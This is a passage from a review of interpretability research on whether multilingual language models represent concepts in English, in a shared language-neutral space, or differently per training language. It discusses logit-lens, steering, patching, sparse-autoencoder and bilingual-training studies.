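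Some of the effect may come from the model's vocabulary instead. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose together with that of English or faster, but with French, German and Russian words, English still rose first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. The detour through English seems to be smaller when the output word is a single token.

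### A hub that need not be English

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended the idea to ordinary text and to models with other dominant languages. They took the name from a theory in neuroscience, in which one brain region combines information that the senses and language supply separately. They hypothesised that inputs with the same meaning have similar states in a model's middle layers, and that these states are easiest to decode in whichever language dominated the training.

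To test the first part, they compared the states at the end of 5,260 English sentences with those at the end of their Chinese translations. The states were more similar for translations than for unrelated sentences on average, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for Llama 2 and Llama 3, for the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2, and for BLOOM, whose training text was relatively balanced between languages.

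For the second part, they gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the model's states were closer to the English translation of the next token than to the Chinese token itself. Baichuan-2's middle states, by contrast, were closer to Chinese even when it was reading English. In BLOOM, no language clearly dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites similar results by Zhong and others for Swallow and LLM-jp, two models with a Japanese focus that default to Japanese.

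So the effect depends on the training mixture, and English is central only because it usually dominates the training data. BLOOM represents translations similarly without passing through states that decode to any one language, so a model can evidently have a shared space that the lens can't decode.

Wu and colleagues also found that when Llama 2 read a Python list such as "[1.0, 2.0,", its middle states were closer to the English word "and" than to the next item in the program. The model probably uses the same states for lists in code and lists in prose, with "and" as the nearest available word, rather than having a concept of a list that depends on English usage. Likewise, when a state for a Chinese sentence decodes to English, the English word could simply be the nearest one available.

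### Content words and grammatical words

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the strongest claim for English. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, they conclude that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English. They let models continue sentences freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, rather than asking for a single correct word. They used four models with different language coverage: Aya-23-35B (23 languages), Llama-3.1-70B (eight), Mixtral-8x22B (five) and Gemma-2-27B (officially only English).

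In one example, Llama continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake. The words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English in the middle layers before the model wrote them in French, but "du" and "le" did not. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb "kweken", which suggests that the model may prepare some words in advance.

To measure this more widely, the researchers had each model generate 720 sentences and decoded the states behind every word. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the decoded tokens included an exact English translation or close synonym of the word, and checked 100 of its judgements by hand. For Mandarin, 71% of words had such a match in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya. Nouns and verbs often had a match, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama and Aya.

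These percentages are probably most useful for comparing models and kinds of words. An English equivalent counts even if it appears only briefly, and the score doesn't include how often other languages appear, for example German while the model is writing French. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English, can't show which language a state is in. The researchers mark how much of the result such words could explain.

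Aya's low score fits the idea that broader training reduces the role of English. But Mixtral scored higher than Llama even though both support French and German. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely more on English, yet Aya is half the size of Llama and relied on English least.

English words such as "water" and "lake" appear inside the model, but grammatical words such as "the" and "of" do not. This fits better with a model that chooses the main concepts in a space close to English and handles the grammar in the language of the text than with one that writes a complete English sentence internally and then translates it, because a complete sentence would include the grammatical words too. Harrasse and colleagues likewise found that the routes to articles were largely specific to one language.

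### English as the easiest output

Evidence from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests another reason why English words appear in the middle layers. In the experiments on the opposite of "small", Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for size and opposites were multilingual, but English had an advantage at the output. The features for large size promoted the English words "large" and "big" more strongly and directly than their French or Chinese equivalents. For other languages, more of the effect passed through additional features for saying a particular word in a particular language.

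The model also needed less of a signal to answer in English. The features for an opening quotation mark in an English text had only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English answer. They worked mainly by suppressing features that held back "large" in English and promoted it in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual and English is its default output.

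If the features respond to the same concept in every language and only connect more strongly to English words, English is the default in the connections to the output. *LinguaMap* (2026) makes a different claim, citing the same work as showing that models often use English as the default internal representation.

Such connections could by themselves produce much of what the logit lens shows. The lens skips the later layers, including any features there for saying a word in French or Chinese, and uses only the direct connection from a middle state to the vocabulary. If that connection is strongest for English, even a language-neutral concept will decode to an English word. This is only a possible explanation for the results in Llama, because Lindsey and colleagues studied a different model with a different tool.

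Another experiment by Schut and colleagues also seems to fit a default at the output. They took a model's states for a question about a country's capital in two languages and mixed them:

mixed state = α × state(Dutch) + (1 − α) × state(English)

As α went from 0 to 1, accuracy generally moved from the model's level in one language to its level in the other, without collapsing in between. The mixture mainly changed the language of the answer. All four models were most likely to answer in English. The researchers treat this tendency as evidence that the space itself is centred on English, but it could equally come from the step that chooses the output language. That answers from the mixtures generally remained accurate is evidence that the languages share much of the representation of the fact.

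### Why the dominant language does better

If the middle layers are shared, why do models usually perform better in English? Harrasse and colleagues could investigate this directly in models they had trained on different language mixtures, because the 12-layer models developed shared middle layers with or without English.

The output language depended mostly on a few features in the late layers, some of which were active on more than half of all tokens in their language. Switching off one language's features and adding another's made words in the new language much more likely, although getting exactly the right word usually took further changes. The dominant language had fewer such features than the others, which one would expect if English is a default that needs little signalling, as in Claude.

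To find out what limits performance in languages other than English, researchers trained a base model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and looked at which features changed. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features became stronger and raised the probability of words in the target language more. So the model mainly had to get better at turning shared concepts into words in these languages.

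But some failures began earlier. In one example, the model had to give the opposite of "men". In the model trained on 90% English, a group of features connecting men and women was active in English but missing in Arabic. It appeared in Arabic once the English share was down to 50%. When the model failed, features for copying "men" tended to dominate. Strengthening the missing group and weakening the copying features produced the right answer. This shows that a model can have a shared concept, and be able to use it, but fail to activate it in a particular language. It is only weak evidence of how close the model was to using the connection unaided, because the researchers had to search over a wide range of strengths, up to 30 times the starting value.

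Tokenization may also partly explain why English still did better in the model where all five languages had equal shares. Harrasse and colleagues built their vocabulary from equal amounts of text in each language, but it still split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English. The Arabic word for "the radar", for example, becomes three meaningless fragments, "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The model's first few layers have to reassemble such words before connecting them to a concept.

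These models had at most about 178 million parameters, and larger ones may have other mechanisms. Still, the results show that a model can perform better in English without its concepts being centred on English. Weak connections at the output, features that fail to activate and words split badly into tokens can all put other languages at a disadvantage within a shared space.

### Whether English usage shapes the concepts

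The evidence that comes closest to this question is from steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's states to change what it writes. To steer towards love, for instance, they can subtract the state for "hate" from the state for "love" and add the result, multiplied by some strength γ:

new state = old state + γ × (state("love") − state("hate"))

Wu and colleagues steered the mood of Llama 3's Spanish and Chinese text using directions derived from either the English words "good" and "bad" or their equivalents in the language of the text. The English directions worked about as well as the native ones, with little loss of fluency. This is good evidence of coordinate alignment, but it doesn't show that English has a special status.

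Schut and colleagues got a result more favourable to English. They steered the generated text towards 72 target words, such as "animal" and "thermodynamics", and added a second direction to set the output language. Steering counted as successful if the target word appeared and the text stayed coherent. English directions generally worked best, even better than directions from the language the model was writing in. They argue that directions from every language should work equally well in a truly universal space.

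That argument assumes that one can measure the directions equally well in every language. Suppose instead that each measured direction is the sum of a common direction and some error:

measured direction(L) = common direction + error(L)

If the error is smallest for English, the English direction will work best in every language even though the underlying concept is neutral. The error is likely to be smallest for English because the models have seen far more English text. In Llama, the target words also averaged 1.4 tokens in English but between 1.8 and 2.1 in the other languages, so information about words in those languages is probably more spread out. The directions from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. If their errors are unrelated and similar in size, the common part accounts for about 80% of each direction's squared length. Schut and colleagues found that part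 of the remaining difference reflects the language rather than noise.

Averaging directions from several languages other than English is one way to tell the two explanations apart. If English only gives a cleaner measurement, the average should do about as well as the English direction. Körner and colleagues made a similar comparison in their patching experiments, and English states generally did better in OLMo-2 but not in EuroLLM when the answer was in Chinese or Russian. So English may have a real advantage in some models but not others.

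Even a real advantage in steering would not show that the concepts follow English usage. Testing that requires a case where English and another language divide up meanings differently. German, for example, has two verbs, "wissen" and "kennen", where English has only "know". If English usage shapes a model's concepts, its states for the two German verbs should be closer together than in a comparable model trained mainly on German. Wendler and colleagues propose related experiments for future work, on words that carry different emotions in different languages and on languages that use one word for two concepts.

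There is some evidence that English influences what models write. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites work by Papadimitriou and others showing that multilingual models tend to favour English-like constructions in other languages. But this evidence concerns grammar rather than concepts, and the tendency need not come from an internal space centred on English. The paper also notes that developers often build multilingual datasets by translating English ones, so a model could learn English-like Finnish from Finnish text translated from English.

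## The view that each training language leaves its mark on concepts

Languages other than English may also shape a model's concepts. Wedding dresses are usually white in English-speaking countries, while brides in China traditionally wear red. A model trained on both English and Chinese text may therefore place "wedding dress" closer to "red" than a model trained only on English. The Chinese text could change the concept the model uses even in English, or the model could form two slightly different concepts, one for each language. The best-controlled evidence concerns changes to English concepts.

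### Forty matched models

Existing models differ in size, design and training text, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of any one language. For *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) therefore trained 40 models with the same design, tokenizer and source of text. Each had about 310 million parameters and 12 layers. The bilingual models each learned English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

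The researchers wrote 50 contrasts, such as "individualism" against "collectivism" and "white" against "red", and measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along each one. In each model, a contrast gives a direction û of length 1, which points from one endpoint to the other. If x is the model's internal state for a concept, the concept's position on the contrast is x · û. The disagreement between models A and B is the average gap between their positions:

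D = average over concepts of |x_A · û_A − x_B · û_B|

In this invented example, positive positions are towards "collectivism". An English-only model places "career" at −1.0, "festival" at 0.5 and "debt" at 0.2, while a bilingual model places them at −0.4, 0.1 and 0.0. The gaps are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so D, their average, is 0.4. Without the absolute values, the movements of +0.6, −0.4 and −0.2 would cancel out and D would be 0, even though the models place all three words differently.

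Two English-only models also disagree somewhat, because training begins from random settings. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore subtract the average disagreement between English-only models that differ only in their random seed:

excess = D(English-only, bilingual) − average D(English-only, English-only)

If that average were 0.3 in the example, the excess would be 0.1.

A bilingual model trained for as long as an English-only one gets half as much English, and giving it the same amount means training it for twice as long. The researchers compared models with equal training time and models with equal amounts of English. They ran each comparison first with the same English documents for both models and then with different ones. Every bilingual model had 1,500 training steps in English and 1,500 in its other language.

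| What the two models have in common | English documents | Steps of the English-only model | Median excess over eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 1,500 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 1,500 | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 3,000 | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 3,000 | 0.32 |

The excess was positive for all eight languages in all four comparisons. But no comparison can match both the amount of English and the total training, so extra training could explain the excess in the first two rows, and less English could explain it in the last two. A control model trained on computer code for its extra 1,500 steps, for example, would help show whether the excess requires a second language.

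#### How large the effect is

The excess is small compared with the ordinary variation between training runs. English-only models with different seeds disagreed by 2.26 on average after 1,500 steps and by 3.20 after 3,000, so adding a language increased the disagreement by roughly 7% to 17%. The seed comparisons came from only three pairs of runs at each training length, and their standard deviations were 0.18 and 0.30, about as large as three of the four medians. If those runs happened to agree unusually well, the excess would look too large for all eight languages, so the 32 positive results are not independent.

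The researchers also give examples of concepts that move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. But they trained only one model for each bilingual condition, so a particular movement could be due to the random seed rather than to, say, Persian. Training several models per language with different seeds would show which movements recur.

Before measuring disagreement, Mukherjee and colleagues aligned each pair of models by fitting a rotation on 3,000 common English words that were not among the 1,000 test concepts. This rotation should cancel out of D, because it turns a concept and the contrast direction together, leaving their product unchanged. Consistent with this, the average excess in the comparisons with shared documents was 0.386 whether the researchers fitted the rotation to the models' internal states or to the lists of numbers that the models look up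 for each token. A more flexible map, which can also stretch the space, gave 0.580. The study is therefore mainly evidence about geometric similarity.

#### Where the effect appears

The disagreement was small at the input, largest on average in the middle layers, and smaller again near the output. It still peaked in the middle layers when the researchers scaled all states to the same length.

Lindsey et al. and Harrasse et al. found that these same middle layers have the most features shared across several languages. The two findings may be compatible, because sharing could cause the change. If a model uses the same features for English and Chinese text, training on Chinese adjusts features that English also depends on, so English concepts should change most where the two languages share the most features.

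The researchers also tested 100 common physical words, including body parts. If the second language changed English concepts by adding its speakers' cultural associations, these words should have moved less than words for food, religion or government. They moved slightly more, with an average excess of 0.483 compared with 0.386. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore describe the change in representation as general rather than specifically cultural. Cultural associations may still contribute, as may competition between the two languages for capacity in a small model.

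#### One model's English against another's

The study compares English concepts across models, not the English and Chinese forms of a concept within one model. A bilingual model could have a single concept of "wedding dress", partway between English and Chinese usage, that it uses identically in both languages. Its concept would then differ from an English-only model's without depending on the language of the prompt. The result is evidence that the training mixture affects concepts, but a model could still have one set of concepts for all languages.

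It is also unclear how far the result extends to larger models. Each bilingual model was trained on about 98 million tokens, much of it from children's books, conversations and subtitles. EuroLLM-1.7B, the model in which Körner and colleagues found shared concepts, was trained on about 40,000 times as many. More training might fix English concepts so firmly that a second language hardly changes them, or it might give the second language more time to change them. The researchers who studied the bilingual models also did not measure whether the differences change what the models write.

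### Language inside a single model

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) looked for traces of language within one model, the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. They took 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the model's states over the tokens of each sentence, then computed an average state for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language, and the other layers were similar. A classifier trained to recognise 200 languages from the model's states scored between 0.88 and 0.91 out of 1 at every layer.

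So the middle layers, which many researchers describe as independent of language, contain plenty of information about which language a text is in. Martins and Dunn also conclude that language is the main factor organising the states at every layer. The closest-average test can't establish that, because even a tiny difference between languages is enough for a perfect score if it is constant. Suppose a state is three numbers. The first two depend on what a sentence is about, and the third is always 0.1 in Portuguese and −0.1 in Spanish. In a set of translated sentences, the first two numbers have the same average in both languages, say zero, so the Portuguese average is (0, 0, 0.1) and the Spanish one is (0, 0, −0.1). Every Portuguese sentence is then closer to the Portuguese average than to the Spanish one, however much the first two numbers vary. Martins and Dunn say that their results don't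 rule out concepts that are independent of language.

They also tested 70 strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"), and concluded that the model leans towards Spanish. The evidence for this is mixed. At layer 8, 77% of the strings were closer to the Portuguese average than to the Spanish or French average. At layer 16, 68% were closest to the French average, as were 97% of the clearly Portuguese strings, although none of these strings could be French. The measure seems unreliable for short strings in the last layer.

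If language is present everywhere, it matters whether a model can vary it separately from everything else. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, examined eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They worked mainly with the lists of numbers that a model uses to score each token at the output. For a pair of languages such as English and French, they subtracted the list for each English word from the list for its French translation and averaged the results. This gave 28 directions, one per pair. They compared directions a and b with an adjusted product:

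⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

Σ is the covariance of the lists across the vocabulary, a table showing how their entries vary together. Its inverse gives less weight to directions along which tokens vary a lot, so these directions don't make unrelated contrasts look similar.

Most pairs of directions with no language in common were close to right angles, which suggests that languages are largely separable. But Marinov and colleagues point out that near-right angles are common in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so they pay more attention to the exceptions. These tended to follow linguistic similarity, and some may reflect spelling instead of meaning. For instance, directions involving German overlapped with one for capital letters, probably because German capitalises all nouns. Adding a language direction to a state made words in that language more likely, but gave little control over the text the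 model then wrote.

These results are better evidence about language identity than about concepts, because the directions are averages over many words, which largely removes anything peculiar to one word. The study also covers only languages written in the Latin alphabet and only the input and output ends of the models, while most of the dispute is about the middle layers.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) got a much more striking result for cultural questions in *Language over Content*. They used 50 questions about everyday culture in seven countries, such as who the most famous football player is, and traced which features influenced which others as Gemma 2 2B answered. They measured the overlap between these paths on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was only 0.01 to 0.03 when they asked about the same country in clearly different languages, such as Korean and English, but 0.04 to 0.60 when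 they asked about different countries in the same language.

Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the paths include the features that recognise the words of the question and those that produce the words of the answer. The measure is also strict, because it compares links between features, and a link can match only if the features at both ends match. If half of the features in each path were shared and the links ran between features at random, only about a quarter of the links could match. Cho and colleagues did not intervene on the features, so the low overlap doesn't show that the model has separate Korean concepts.

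### A language marker or an altered concept

Defenders of shared concepts can accept nearly all of this evidence. A model has to keep track of which language to answer in, and it can do so while representing the concept itself the same way in every language.

A language marker is the language part of the earlier sum of a concept part, a language part and a remainder. It shifts every concept in a language in the same way. An altered concept has a remainder that changes how it relates to other concepts. In an invented example, a state has three numbers. The first stands for weddings, the second runs from white (negative) to red (positive), and the third is the language marker. The English "wedding dress" is (4, −2, 1). If Chinese only adds its own marker, its version is (4, −2, −1), and subtracting each language's average state makes the two identical. If Chinese also alters the concept, its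 version might be (4, 1, −1), and the two still differ in the second number, white versus red, after the subtraction.

#### Evidence for a separate marker

Patching experiments suggest that at least part of the language signal is a fixed shift. Qian and Scherrer copied states from prompts that ask Gemma-3-4B for English into prompts that ask for another language. From layer 16, this usually switched the output to English, and it made no measurable difference whether the copied state came from the same sentence or an unrelated one. Adding a single vector, the average difference between the two sets of prompts, worked about as well. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order, with a default to English appearing before the content. However, this shift concerns the language of the output, and a model might mark the language of the words it reads differently.

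#### How much the marker leaves unexplained

The mark a language leaves can't be just a constant shift added to every representation. If it were, translations of a problem into eleven languages would differ from one another along at most ten directions. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, estimated ten such directions from translated competition maths problems and applied them to 250 school-level problems from another collection, in the same eleven languages. At the layers where the directions did worst, somewhat past the middle of each model, they accounted for only 24% to 46% of the squared difference between translations. The change of collection is not the main reason for these low figures. For new problems from the original collection, ten directions still accounted for only 48% at one such layer of Qwen2.5-7B,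 and a hundred directions for 74%.

So the remainder can be larger than the marker. But these are maths problems, with the same content and answer in every language, so much of the remainder probably comes from wording, word order and the way each language splits into tokens. Punglia and colleagues say it could also include changes in how the model represents the mathematics. Still, a large remainder is poor evidence of altered concepts, because it appears even where nobody would expect the concepts to differ.

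#### Concepts of value

An early attempt to compare concepts more directly came from Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*. They studied seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, in 16 languages and three families of models: LLaMA2-chat, Qwen-chat and BLOOMZ. For each concept they collected pairs of opposite texts, such as a request for instructions on making breakfast and one for instructions on making a bomb, and averaged the differences between the model's states:

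concept vector(L) = average of [state(positive text, L) − state(negative text, L)]

Both texts in a pair are in the same language, so the subtraction removes any fixed marker of that language. The resulting vector is closer to the concept itself, but it still differed between languages. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, the English vectors differed from those for other languages, which resembled one another. In BLOOMZ-7B1, whose training text was more balanced, the outliers were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, each of which made up at most 0.5% of the training text. The vectors were most similar across languages in the middle layers.

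The results for BLOOMZ could be due to noise, because a model trained on little Chichewa will give poor measurements of concepts in that language. Noise is a less likely explanation for LLaMA2, where the outlier was English, the model's strongest language. Translation might also have set English apart, because Google Translate produced all the other versions from it and may have given them shared quirks. But BLOOMZ received the same texts, and its English vectors did not stand apart, so the difference must depend at least partly on the model. The obvious explanation is the dominance of English in LLaMA2's training text. Because all the texts had the same English source, the study provides little evidence about whether "fairness" means something different in Japanese usage, and the researchers left cultural differences for later work.

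The more recent *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dilemmas about 12 values that the Chinese government promotes, such as patriotism and the rule of law. The dilemmas were written in Chinese and translated into five other languages. The models' answers varied with the language. Mistral-7B's average support for the values was 64 in Chinese but 88 in English. Yet vectors derived from the Chinese texts increased support in all five other languages, which the researchers take as a sign that languages partly share these representations. A model can evidently have a vector for a value that works in two languages and still endorse that value more in one of them. However, because the opposing option in each dilemma favours short-term or personal gain, the vector may represent unselfish behaviour in general instead of a particular value such as patriotism.

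#### Relations between basic words

Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, used another method that removes a fixed marker. They took the representations of 196 basic concepts in 81 languages from two older models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R-large, and subtracted each language's average. They then ranked all pairs of concepts by similarity within each language and compared the rankings between languages. The average rank correlation was only about 0.09 in one model and 0.07 in the other. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1, and shuffled labels would give about 0.

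The results suggest that these languages have little in common beyond a fixed marker, but may overstate the difference. The study used isolated words and took the states from the last layer, where other studies find more language-specific information. It also has no equivalent of the seed comparison in *Double Trouble* to show how well two measurements of the same language agree, so one can't tell how much of the difference is noise.

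In both models, the rankings agreed more for sociocultural concepts than for concepts of nature and motion. This may be surprising, because customs vary more from place to place than water or birds do. However, Wang and colleagues count numerals, colours and times as sociocultural, which may account for some of the agreement. Still, the result is consistent with *Double Trouble*, in which physical words moved at least as much as cultural ones. Neither study supports the idea that a language mainly affects culture-specific concepts.

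#### What would tell the two apart

Asking a model about wedding dresses in English and Chinese would not show whether its concept of them differs between the two languages. Later layers could combine one unchanged concept with the language marker and answer "white" in English and "red" in Chinese. Either an altered concept or the language marker could affect the content of an answer, including policy advice.

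A better test would use some concepts, such as "wedding dress", for which English and Chinese usage differs in a known direction, and others, such as "snow", for which it doesn't. Researchers would take the English and Chinese representations of each concept from a single model and subtract each language's average. If Chinese adds only a language marker, the two representations of "wedding dress" should then differ about as much as two English ones taken from differently worded sentences, and in no particular direction. If Chinese alters the concept, the Chinese representation of "wedding dress" should be closer to red than the English one is, while "snow" should show no such shift.

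The last step would be to add the English average to the Chinese form of "wedding dress" and patch the result into an English sentence about the colour of a dress. If "red" becomes more likely than it does after a patch from another English sentence, the model uses the difference. If not, the two forms may still differ, but later layers don't use the difference to predict the colour.

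## Whether similar representations can replace one another

The three views differ on how similar representations must be for a concept to count as shared. If concepts are independent of language, the Finnish representation of "law" should work as well as the English one when an experimenter substitutes it in an English sentence. If concepts are centred on English, the swap might work better in one direction than in the other. If each language marks its concepts, swaps should cause some disruption in both directions, even when the similarity score is high. The patching studies of single nouns used a fairly easy test, since they checked only whether the model produced the right word.

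### Swapping features between two solutions of one problem

Bogdanov and Huang compared similarity and interchangeability directly in five open models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Each model attempted 250 school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, writing out its reasoning. They kept only the problems that a model got right in all six languages, which left 60 for Llama, the fewest, and 202 for the larger Qwen, the most. They replayed the solutions to record each model's internal states, and trained sparse autoencoders at 11 to 20 layers of each model.

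To move features from an English solution into a German one, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take the German state at some token, and the English state at the token equally far from the end of its solution.
2. Encode both as lists of feature strengths, with at most 128 active features in each.
3. Find the features that are active in both lists.
4. In the German list, overwrite the strengths of these shared features with the English values and leave the rest alone.
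5. Turn the mixed list back into a state, and add whatever part of the German state the autoencoder had failed to rebuild:

new state = decoded(mixed list) + [German state − decoded(German list)]

6. Run the remaining layers and compare the next-token probabilities at the end of the reasoning with the original ones.

For example, if a feature for "the answer follows" has strength 3 in German and 5 in English, the swap sets it to 5. A feature that is active only in German stays unchanged. The test therefore leaves out features specific to one language, which should account for much of the difference if the third view is right.

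| Model | Active features shared between languages | Swaps that changed the most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 18–63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 13–38% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 5–13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% |

The ranges cover the layers studied. The shared fraction rose with depth in the two Qwen models, from 11–15% to 50–62%, but stayed roughly constant in Gemma and Llama. All five models are broadly similar in size, so size alone can't explain these differences.

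Swaps disrupted Gemma the most, although it shared the most features. This is partly because a swap changes well over a hundred features in Gemma and only five to eight in Llama. Gemma's features were shared far more often, but the average change in the probabilities per shared feature was about the same in Gemma and Llama, at 0.014 and 0.012 (measured by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes).

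Many of Gemma's shared features probably have little to do with the particular problem. At layer 21, values from a different problem were no more disruptive than values from the same problem (0.0081 against 0.0088 per feature), while randomly shuffled values were about seven times as disruptive. Gemma uses about 90% of the same features whatever the problem is. Bogdanov and Huang found that many of the most consistently shared features in four of the models respond to the full stop after the final answer or to the verb that introduces it. But across all models, values from the same problem were less disruptive than values from a different one in 12 of 14 comparisons, so some shared features do carry information about the problem.

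It is hard to tell how much of the disruption comes from language. Two solutions can also differ in wording and step order, and tokens equally far from the end may belong to different steps. The same-language control replayed a solution against itself, so it could not show any disruption. A swap between two separately written English solutions would be a better baseline. If that changed Gemma's next token as often as an English-German swap, language would not be the cause.

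The sample is also limited to problems that a model solves in all six languages, which are the ones where its representations are most likely to match. The test set for Llama contained only about nine problems.

### More similarity without more interchangeability

Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second autoencoder at each layer, which they call geometry-invariant. Besides rebuilding the states, it had to give similar features to states from the same problem, whatever the language. For each state, the extra penalty is roughly

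−log [sum of exp(s / 0.1) over states from the same problem / sum of exp(s / 0.1) over all other states]

where s is the cosine similarity between two lists of feature strengths. The penalty is small when states from one problem look more alike than states from different problems.

Similarity between languages, measured by CKA on the features, rose at nearly every layer of every model. In Qwen, swaps became less disruptive per shared feature at all 25 layers. In Gemma, they became more disruptive at all 16 layers, although CKA rose by 0.25 to 0.41. Llama had the largest rise in CKA, up to 0.67, but swaps became less disruptive at only 7 of its 17 layers. In Phi, they became less disruptive at 7 of 20.

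The two runs used the same models but different autoencoders. The higher scores therefore mean only that changing the autoencoder made the descriptions of the same internal states more similar across languages, not that the languages had moved closer together inside the models.

#### How a high score can miss what matters

A similarity score gives most weight to the directions in which states vary most, whereas a later layer may depend on a direction in which they vary very little. In this invented example, the first number separates money from weather, and the second separates welcome things from unwelcome ones:

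| Concept | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| grant | (10, 1) | (10, −1) |
| tax | (10, −1) | (10, 1) |
| sunshine | (−10, 1) | (−10, 1) |
| hail | (−10, −1) | (−10, −1) |

CKA between the two languages is above 0.999, and every translation pair has a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. But a later layer that uses only the second number in each word's vector will treat a grant as unwelcome in language B. Putting B's vector for "grant" into a sentence in language A makes it mean "tax".

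*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proved more generally that representation and function can change independently in simple networks with two layers of multiplication. Such a network computes W₂W₁x from an input x, and its internal state is W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the internal state but not the output, because the two changes cancel. In one demonstration, the network solved its task perfectly with internal states that formed the outline of an elephant. The same internal states can also produce different outputs if W₂ differs. These results compare different networks, whereas two languages in one model pass through the same later layers. Identical states at every token would therefore guarantee identical output, but states that are only similar, like those in the table, would not.

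CKA can also be too high for purely statistical reasons. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the score approaches its maximum when there are few samples and many dimensions. Bogdanov and Huang chose their layers using one state per problem, which gave them at most 250 samples, each with 2,048 to 3,072 dimensions.

### Dependence on the autoencoder

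A different autoencoder might find different features in the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random starting point and found that just 30% of the features in one large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B recurred. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features, the type Bogdanov and Huang used, depended more on the starting point than an older type did. This may matter less than it seems, because the features that recur carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions, according to Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. It would still be useful to know whether Gemma's 90% holds with a different random starting point.

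A more specific worry is that Bogdanov and Huang trained their autoencoders on standardised states but ran the main swaps on raw ones, which have a different scale. When they repeated six comparisons on standardised states, the number of shared features changed, and the other autoencoder did better in three of them, all in Llama and Phi. The two Qwen results held. They could not check Gemma's result because the one layer they tried produced no valid swaps.

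Features can also miss something that the model uses. Qian and Scherrer tried to switch Gemma-3-4B's output to English. With hand-checked language features, only 0–5% of outputs were in English, compared with 76–97% with whole states, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the states well. They couldn't run the test on Llama-3.1-8B because the reconstruction was too poor.

A feature that is active in every language may still do nothing for a given task. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that help start a translation, in four settings that varied the languages of the instruction, source and output. They found 22 recurring features in each of two models, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Only one feature in each model consistently improved translation when doubled and harmed it when removed. In Gemma 2, doubling that feature helped in all 23 language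 combinations tested, including some without any English. Most of the other 21 had small or inconsistent effects, even in the settings where the researchers had found them.

### Shared codes for a task

A function vector is a compact internal code for a task, such as "translate this word". To build one, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, gave models lists of English words with their French, German or Spanish translations. They then shuffled the translations so that the pairs no longer matched, and picked out the most useful attention heads with the kind of restoration test that Lasnier and colleagues used. The sum of these heads' average outputs on correct lists is the function vector v. The researchers added it to the model's state h in prompts without examples:

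new state = h + α‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The middle factor keeps the size of the push in proportion to the size of the state.

A vector from a single pair of languages, such as English to French, moved the correct translation up the model's ranking in ten target languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. When the input was "password", the Spanish and Russian words for it were among the tokens that gained most in Gemma-2-2B. Depending on the model, six to eight of the ten most useful attention heads were the same for every target language. Removing the vector's direction harmed translation into several languages but changed scores on other tasks by at most one or two percentage points.

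This is good evidence for a common "translate" operation, but not for identical concepts. Every input word was English, so the experiment never replaced an English concept with a Hindi or French one. The operation could work equally well on concepts that differ between languages. The effect may also be small in practice, because a word that rises from 10,000th to 5,000th place is still far from being the model's answer. The test used only single words and three models with just 2 to 3 billion parameters.

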